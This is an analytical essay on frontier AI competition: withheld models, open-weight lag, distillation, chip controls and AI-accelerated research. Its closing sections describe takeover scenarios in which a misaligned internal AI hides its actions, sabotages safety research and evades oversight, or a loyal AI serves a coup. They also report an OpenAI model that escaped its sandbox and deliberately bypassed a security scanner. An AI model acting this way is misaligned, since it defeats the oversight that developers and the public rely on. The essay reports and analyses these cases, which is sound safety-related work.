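The evidence so far covers only public models, but a project on its way to dominance might keep its best model private. Companies have withheld finished models since before the race became public. According to TIME, Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and appeared to the public to be the early leader.

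The clearest recent case is Claude Mythos. In late March 2026, a configuration error exposed internal Anthropic documents about a new model larger than the company's Opus models. A draft announcement described it as "far ahead of any other AI model" in cyber capabilities, and Anthropic was giving early access to people who work on cybersecurity. The draft also called the model very expensive to run, so Anthropic held it back because of cost as well as caution. Anthropic released a public version of a Mythos model, Fable 5, on 9 June.

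OpenAI's apparent 5.8-point lead on 23 April, one of the gaps above, compares GPT-5.5 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but Anthropic had already had Mythos for at least a month. Epoch lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so we can't say who was ahead that day. OpenAI also had at least one stronger model in-house that spring, which had solved three open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch lists Google's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and without a score.

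Even a released model may be more capable than its public score shows. Fable 5 shares its base model with Mythos 5, but it passes some requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to the weaker Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis saw this in about 8 percent of cases when it tested Fable 5. Organisations still have to apply for access to Mythos with version 5.2.

Since every developer withholds something, these private leads partly cancel out:

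private gap = public gap + leader's withholding time − follower's withholding time

Suppose the leader is 0.7 months ahead in public, as Anthropic was on 1 September. If the leader and the follower both withhold their models for three months, the private gap is still 0.7 months. If the leader withholds for three months and the follower for one, the gap is 2.7 months. With delays as long as those we have seen, two companies that are tied in public could be a few months apart in private, but not several years.

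The delays may get longer. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If it goes on improving its models internally, its public scores will become a less and less reliable guide to its position. Developers could also have a commercial reason to withhold models. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the first company with a superhuman AI would keep it secret and use it to trade in financial markets, because this would pay better than selling access. Mowshowitz agrees that trading would pay better in the short run, but he thinks the owner of a true superintelligence would have far better uses for it.

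Secrecy would also weaken several forces that have kept the race close. Rivals copied o1 after OpenAI had shown that it worked, but they might not know that a secret advance existed to catch up with. They also can't study or distil outputs they can't see. Engineers would still change jobs, and secrets would still leak, as the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code did in the same week as the Mythos documents.

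## How quickly do open-weight models catch up?

When an open-weight model matches an OpenAI model, the capability spreads further than when Google matches it, because anyone with enough hardware can run the open-weight model and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. The open-weight lag therefore limits how long a few closed developers can keep a capability to themselves and determines how long defenders have to prepare for misuse.

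### Timing a lag

The lag of open-weight models is usually measured from the date a closed model first reaches a given score to the date an open-weight model matches it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On the tests where R1 was the first open model to match o1-preview, the lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

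It isn't obvious whether those 4.3 months describe September 2024 or January 2025. The backward-looking lag is the age of the frontier that today's best open model matches. The forward-looking lag is the time open models will need to match today's best closed model. If closed models first reach a score s on date C(s) and open models on date O(s), then on day t

backward lag = t − C(best open score on day t)

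forward lag = O(best closed score on day t) − t

We can't calculate the second lag yet, because it ends on a future date. Averaging the recent lags that have ended doesn't solve the problem, because that average includes only the levels open models reached quickly and leaves out the harder ones they haven't reached yet.

The backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) shows this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on the same scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

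Release-day figures therefore show the lag at its lowest, before it grows again until the next open leader appears. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release day, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on its own. If a new open leader appeared every 90 days, always 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 64 + 90/2, or 109 days.

The best American open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The short lag depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights, and companies change their minds about this. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in 2024 calling open source "the Path Forward", but Meta has since moved towards closed models. Baidu moved towards open ones after R1.

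### Estimates from three months to ten

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap had sometimes closed. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for January to May 2026 isn't good evidence that the lag has grown since its October estimate. The new figure is well inside the October estimate's interval, and by May Epoch had switched from averaging the lag over score levels to averaging it over days.

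Epoch also uses a lenient test for catching up. It resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates every model's score each time, and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months. That fits better with the average gap of 8 points on Epoch's index, which is about 6.9 months of progress at 14 points a year.

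The main evidence on cyberattacks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran attacks on simulated company networks. One has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with a model almost seven months older. AISI counts the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

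Later figures are similar. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tests in October 2026. Open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate is based on METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. That seems unlikely if open models advance mainly by copying closed ones, so the growth rates deserve less trust than the estimated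 lag.

The largest lags show up on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public.

| Date | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's general index, since 2023 | 3.5 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 if the open model must score higher) |
| First half of 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| First half of 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
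| July 2026 | AISI's cyber tests | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| September 2026 | Mozilla's fit to METR's task lengths | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka, on the Progress Index | 3.1 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different standards for what counts as a match. Raschka counts R1 as 130 days behind OpenAI's model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the same lag at 8.5 months. On its selection of benchmarks, the first R1 was still 12.1 points below OpenAI's model, and only an updated R1 in May 2025 closed the gap.

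They also claim that the catch-up time has halved with each era of AI models. In the current era of agents, they say Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. Those are falls of about 44% and 29% from 8.5 months, so only the first is close to a halving. With only three eras, I wouldn't extrapolate the trend.

Public benchmarks overstate the ability of open models more than private benchmarks do. Their questions and answers circulate on the internet, so they can end up in a model's training data (contamination). A developer can also train on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this, so it warns that its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

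Private benchmarks are biased in the opposite direction. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service. Some hosts have software bugs or other problems that slightly worsen a model's performance, and testers may not notice. This makes the open model look further behind than it is.

Neither kind of benchmark is enough to determine how useful the models are. Cloutier and colleagues say that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite score, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this preference partly to the better software Anthropic provides around its model and partly to the limits of benchmarks. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

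For dangerous skills, the lag of four to seven months found in cyber tests is a better guide than Raschka's 93 days, which comes from a general index. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out, and significantly weaker than the best closed American ones. But a model half a year behind can still do harm. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

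The direction of the trend is also unclear. On the 17 public and private benchmarks in the table, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew. AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Both findings can be right because they cover different skills, and AISI's test includes GLM-5.2, a stronger model from June. On the forward-looking lag, AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

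### How much is distillation?

Open-weight developers stay close behind the leaders with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). Ho considers three ways to make up for this: inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of their models. He doubts that the first two help poorer companies much more than richer ones, which also employ excellent researchers and can read whatever the open developers publish.

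The third way is distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This spares the developer much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model.

DeepSeek openly distilled its own model R1, using its outputs to train several smaller models. R1 scored 79.8 percent on competition mathematics problems. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent, so a small model can't learn everything the larger one can do. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

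Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If it cuts the need to a third, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power still has only about 30% of what it needs. The company would also have to do some large-scale trial-and-error training of its own, since copied answers alone don't teach a model to reason well in a wide range of situations.

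The extent of distillation is disputed. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the misuse of accounts and the efforts to get round the developers' controls. CyberInsider reports that they consider distillation central to these companies' strategy.

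SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reports the most specific charge, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Mozilla called this "asserted, and unshown". Artificial Analysis already had a score for K3 on 17 July, 38 days after Fable 5 came out. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but probably not the whole model.

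Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, aimed at skills such as coding and tool use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but its own records put it in a good position to count the exchanges. It can't see how much the exchanges improved Moonshot's models.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that Zhipu keeps up mainly because it is very good at building models, having developed the GLM series since 2021. Nobody has published a measurement that separates the effect of skill from that of distillation. The best test would be to cut off the supply of outputs used for distillation and see whether the lag grows. American developers have begun trying to cut off that supply.

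### Are chip controls widening the Chinese lag?

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) claims that Chinese models may fall nine months behind, up from three to six months. It gives two causes. First, the American government has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Second, Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and developers now hide more of their models' reasoning.

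Tom's Hardware cites other outlets for the effects: Reuters for a claim that Zhipu delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, Bloomberg for a surplus of computing capacity in the region, and The Information for DeepSeek's trouble with distillation. It gives no source or calculation for the nine-month figure.

Release delays are a plausible cause of a longer lag. If a company delays its next model by two months, the lag grows by two months unless another company publishes a better model in the meantime. Moonshot did so in November, when it released K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind the frontier.

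The evidence that the gap has already widened is weaker. Tom's Hardware cites the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which K3.1 Pro scored 47, 18 points behind Fable 5.2. That is a large gap in points, but it doesn't show how long ago a closed model reached K3.1 Pro's level. Raschka puts that lag at about three months. The Tom's Hardware article also cites Epoch for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Epoch's own summary of its October finding applies that figure only to cyber capabilities.

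Nine months would also be less of a change than it sounds, because Epoch's average for Chinese models since 2023 was already seven. (That average includes closed Chinese models, and uses a different method from Mozilla's.)

I'd treat nine months as a forecast for 2027, because training a model takes months and the new rules would mostly affect models released later. If the lag reaches nine months, we would still have to work out whether Chinese developers had slowed down or American ones had sped up.

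There are good reasons to expect the gap to widen somewhat. In April, Ho thought it was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulty making enough advanced chips. He quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, who said the gap might already be growing. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 quadrillion when running models, so China would need about 25 Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's on that measure. Smuggled chips and rented computing power could make up part of the difference, so the rules on renting matter.

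### Who can run what they download?

Someone with a good graphics card at home has to wait longer for an open model to match the frontier than a company with a server room does. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for serving it, according to Tom's Hardware, and the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on Mozilla's chart, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

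Most people who want a large open model can rent access to one. The hosting company Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. AISI allowed each attempt at its simulated attacks up to 100 million tokens, so Fireworks processes enough tokens each day for 400,000 full-length attempts. AISI estimates that each one costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, or $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. A million attempts would cost $46 million or $1.2 million, and many governments could afford either.

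But a hosting company can close a customer's account. To avoid that, an attacker has to own the chips or steal time on them, and a million instances need a great many. As a made-up example, if 64 chips could run 500 instances of K3 at once, a million would need 128,000.

In Karnofsky's argument, hundreds of millions of copies run on the computing power that trained the original, and downloading the weights doesn't provide any of that power. A thousand small organisations could each run a few hundred copies of K3 for their own purposes, but only the owner of a very large data centre, or someone who had taken control of one, could put half a million copies to work on a single project.

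## Does AI-run research turn a small lead into a large one?

A developer with enough computing power to run half a million copies of its best model could use them to build the next one. If the copies do research faster than people, the first developer to rely on them pulls further ahead while its rivals still depend on people. This is the compounding assumption, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much a head start could matter.

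### What three months could become

Suppose AI multiplies a developer's research pace by s as soon as its models reach some level of ability. The leader reaches that level first and the follower reaches it L months later. Let an "old month" be the progress a developer used to make in a month. Until the follower crosses the threshold, the leader gains s old months every month and the follower gains one. After t months the gap, in old months, is

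gap = L + (s − 1) × t

When the follower crosses, t equals L and the gap is s × L. Both developers then move at the same pace, so the gap stops growing.

With a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, the gap, measured in months of progress at the old pace, grows from 3 to 12 after one month, 21 after two and 30 after three. From then on, the leader's models are two and a half years ahead by that measure, although the follower still reaches every level three months after the leader.

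On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's public lead was about 0.7 months over OpenAI and 4.6 months over Google. If research ran twice as fast, those leads would equal about 1.4 and 9.2 months of progress at the earlier pace.

### If the pace keeps changing

The pace needn't jump once and stay there. As long as the follower repeats the leader's path L months later,

gap = L × the leader's average pace over the last L months

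Suppose AI-run research starts at twice the old pace and doubles in speed every six months. After two years, a follower three months behind the leader trails by 81 months of progress at the old pace, or nearly seven years.

By the same formula, the gap shrinks when research slows. If a tenfold speed-up lasts six months and research then returns to its old pace, the gap peaks at 30 months of old-pace progress and is back to 3 by the ninth month. The leader would have to do something decisive during the speed-up.

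Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think such spurts are likely, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. If training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts what one step needs to almost nothing, the total falls by almost half. It then stops falling until AI improves the other step. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses its chips at 50 percent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

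The other extreme is an explosion that reaches its limit within a fixed time, like Yudkowsky's scenario of engineers who run on their own chips. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. It requires the generation time, which is how long AI takes to produce better AI, to shrink rapidly towards zero. This happens in Yudkowsky's scenario because each doubling takes half as long as the last. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, growth could still be faster than exponential, but capability would stay finite at every date.

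*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as one of three things that determine how strongly the feedback shows up, along with how much of the potential gain survives the development process and how much harder further progress becomes.

### If the follower copies or rents

Copying limits L. Rivals needed about four months to produce reasoning models after OpenAI previewed o1. If copying still took four months at s = 10, a follower that would otherwise be a year behind would trail by 40 old months instead of 120. The follower would be only four months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability would be much larger than a four-month lag produced at the old pace of research.

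Renting the leader's model could help the follower more. If the leader starts selling its research AI W months after crossing the threshold, and W is less than L, the follower speeds up then, before its own models are good enough. The gap becomes

gap = L + (s − 1) × W

With L = 3, s = 10 and W = 1, the gap is 12 old months, which the follower can cover in 1.2 months at its new pace, so the calendar lag has shrunk. Developers already sell tools of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributed 4.5 percent of public code changes on GitHub to Anthropic's Claude Code.

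Methods can spread too, and Anthropic evidently thinks its own would help its rivals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the decision to withhold details of its speed-up. He called the details commercially sensitive and defended withholding them partly because they could give others "a roadmap" to go faster.

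### If something else sets the pace

AI may speed up only part of the work. If it makes a share f of research k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

s = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would only make it 5 times faster, because the other 20 percent takes as long as before. According to The Next Web, Claude already writes code so quickly at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint.

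Computing power could be a harder constraint to overcome. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to finish, progress depends more on chips and less on how clever the AI researcher is. The developer with the most chips then gains the most, and that may not be the developer with the best model.

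A lead can also grow because better models earn more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates within individual AI companies. It favours the company that earns the most, or that investors expect to earn the most.

### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, whose R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy.

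In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records for the index. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that AI may be grading AI's work.

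The share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research, though. Claude could lead 26 percent of the tasks and barely affect the pace if researchers were always waiting for something else.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI progress at Anthropic has sped up. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR took no payment for the work, but it used Anthropic's models for free. The main result, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's version of Epoch's index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the measure has problems, METR wouldn't be surprised if the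 true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI causes about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7. Most of this comes from Claude assisting people, since METR heard that fully autonomous contributions are still minor. This helps explain why the faster period starts in October 2025, at least four months before Claude led even 1 percent of the work. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

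The estimate may be too high. It covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's caveat that "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

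Anthropic's published estimates have been lower. In August it publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report was closer to METR's view. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, it considered a figure above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document Anthropic publishes with a model) gave a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

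Other measures give much larger numbers. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this means each researcher gets at least twice as much done, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

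| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Models from all developers since October 2025, METR's estimate | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models including unreleased ones, METR's estimate | 1.9 |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic | 8 |
| Productivity according to Anthropic's staff | about 12 |

METR treats the staff polls as very weak evidence, and its own survey of AI users gives reason to distrust such answers. In that survey, which METR (2026) published in May, people typically said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff, who knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains, gave the lowest estimates of value.

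A twelvefold speedup for individuals and a twofold speedup for the company can both be right. By Amdahl's law, this happens if AI speeds up about 55 percent of the work twelvefold. Even a much faster AI couldn't speed up the company more than 2.2 times unless it also took over some of the other 45 percent. Growth in Claude-led work therefore matters more for the future pace than another doubling of staff's self-reported productivity.

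### Will the acceleration feed itself?

A one-off doubling would multiply every lead by two and then stop. For leads to keep growing, each improvement in AI has to speed up the next one. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration: AI alone is enough to make progress faster and faster, with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another:

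(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

The return to research measures how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If the product is below 1, each round of improvement is proportionally smaller than the last, and growth slows unless more people or chips make up the difference. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises.

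One estimate based on Epoch's index is that each extra point of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. A rough estimate from the same analysis puts the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at 9 percent per point. At 15 points a year, 9 percent per point compounds to about a 3.6-fold rise in research productivity each year, and 15 percent to an eightfold rise. The required gain is large, but according to the analysis, the actual gain per point has probably been increasing.

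Both numbers are uncertain. In a METR (2026) note about the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power goes to AI agents doing research. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing those figures.

METR's finding of a doubling is consistent with the 9 percent, because AI can make research twice as fast without being able to make it faster indefinitely. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, which somewhat favours further acceleration. But METR isn't confident about the bottlenecks and changed its mind about them several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted that analysis.

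Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects models to become central to AI development, but it predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential because each extra batch of agents and computing power will bring more waste and repetition. Mowshowitz expects the opposite. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he quotes Benjamin Todd's projection of nearly full automation at Anthropic by the end of 2027. Todd's projection extends an Anthropic index that had risen for only six months, and the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that we do not yet have an AI that designs its own successor.

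### Have the leads grown?

If AI-run research compounds a lead, the gap in capability should grow, but the calendar lag need not. In the basic arithmetic, the lag stays at L however large s becomes, so a steady lag of three or four months for open-weight models on general tests doesn't rule out strong compounding.

AI-run research hasn't clearly turned a small lead into a large one among the leading public models. If Anthropic moved at 1.9 times the old pace from October 2025 while OpenAI stayed at about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, Anthropic would have gained about 12 points on OpenAI by September 2026. It was 0.8 points ahead by then, so it would have had to start nearly 12 points, or about nine months, behind. More probably, OpenAI sped up too, or much of Anthropic's gain is in models it hasn't released.

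The public frontier as a whole doesn't show a doubling either. If the best public score had risen at 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025, the average from September 2024 to September 2026 would have been around 21 points a year. Epoch estimated it at 14. Public models appear later than internal ones, so that average could still miss a recent acceleration.

METR's estimates hint at a growing lead. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR puts Anthropic's rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier pace, compared with 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Taken literally, these figures would mean that Anthropic gains about six months of progress, at the old pace, on the general trend each year. But METR offers two less dramatic explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models'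 abilities, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The estimate for Anthropic also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis.

AI probably does speed up research, as the compounding assumption requires, but whether this turns a small lead into a large one hasn't yet been tested. A twofold speed-up would increase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 0.7 to 1.4 months, measured at the old pace of progress, and Epoch's scores are far too uncertain to detect that change. We would also need to compare a developer that had automated much of its research with one that hadn't, and Anthropic and OpenAI are too alike for this. OpenAI has published its own data on how AI affects its research, and according to The Indian Express it is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. Companies further behind could use AI in their research too, since they can rent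 models from both.

Unreleased models could provide a better test, because rivals can't rent them. Anthropic finished training three between July and October, and staff said the best one made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had, raising their productivity from 6 times the old level to 12. With AI speeding up 55 percent of the work, that improvement raises the company's pace by only about 9 percent. If AI did 90 percent of the work, the same improvement would raise it by 43 percent. A developer that keeps its best model to itself therefore gains a larger advantage as it automates more of its research.

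## Is a developer's internal AI workforce a single actor?

Even if several developers are close in public rankings, one dominant AI could still emerge from inside a single company. The argument is that tens of thousands of instances of one model share the same weights, codebase, credentials and goals, and their job is to build the next model. If they acted together, they would be one very large actor inside the company.

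Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) made an early version of this argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for the safety organisation Apollo Research. They expected developers to keep their best systems in-house, both to automate research and to deny rivals access. They also thought an internal system might have fewer safeguards than the version customers get, and permission to change its own training code or even the software that monitors it. They found no public evidence about which permissions developers granted.

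### Two routes to a takeover

The first route starts with a misaligned AI. In one of Stix and colleagues' scenarios, a company tells an AI to improve AI research. It does well, so the company gives it harder work, more computing power and less supervision. Ethics reviews and disputes among the staff slow it down, and it gets more done when it quietly works around them. Training rewards this, and the AI comes to seek resources and avoid oversight whatever its task. It hides its actions, weakens safety research that might expose it and gains influence over its successors. By the time the staff find out, millions of copies may be running across the company and its partners.

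In the second route, the AI does exactly what its users ask. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. They use it for persuasion and elaborate schemes, and eventually to seize power from an elected government. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or talk, but here AI workers replace them. The plotters could secure the AI's loyalty through training or through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each request. Stix and colleagues mention a rogue employee who tampers with training so that every later generation of models stays loyal to that employee, possibly without the company knowing.

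These routes need different kinds of unity. A misaligned workforce has to share an aim that nobody assigned to it, while a loyal one only has to obey the same people, which is what companies build their AI workforces to do. Better alignment with the user's wishes therefore closes off the first route but can make the second easier. One route can also lead to the other. Plotters who can't let other people check their AI have to trust it, and if it is misaligned, it could keep the power it seized for them.

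### How big are the workforces?

Mint reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of those decisions came from these agents, each agent made at least one about every 80 seconds on average, day and night.

By mid-2026 Claude was writing about 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web. Amodei had predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, which was slightly too early. At Google, AI generated a little over a quarter of new code in 2024.

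Anthropic says that an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total and nearly 700 a day, although a block doesn't prove that an agent was trying to do harm. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for more automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Software therefore does nearly all the supervision of individual actions.

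Claude also does some of the safety research that a misaligned version would have reason to sabotage. In one week in July, about 12 percent of the computing power for AI-driven research at Anthropic went to safety work.

These are the company's own figures, and they cover one developer. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees. Those evaluators could check the counts and establish what each agent can open or change, which matters more for the argument than the number of agents.

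### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the most detailed public account of an internal model misbehaving. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. It often kept trying when it met a security restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for them on the public site GitHub. After finding a useful improvement, the model spent an hour looking for and finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the result. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security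 scanner blocked it, it deliberately bypassed the scanner and said so in its comments to the user.

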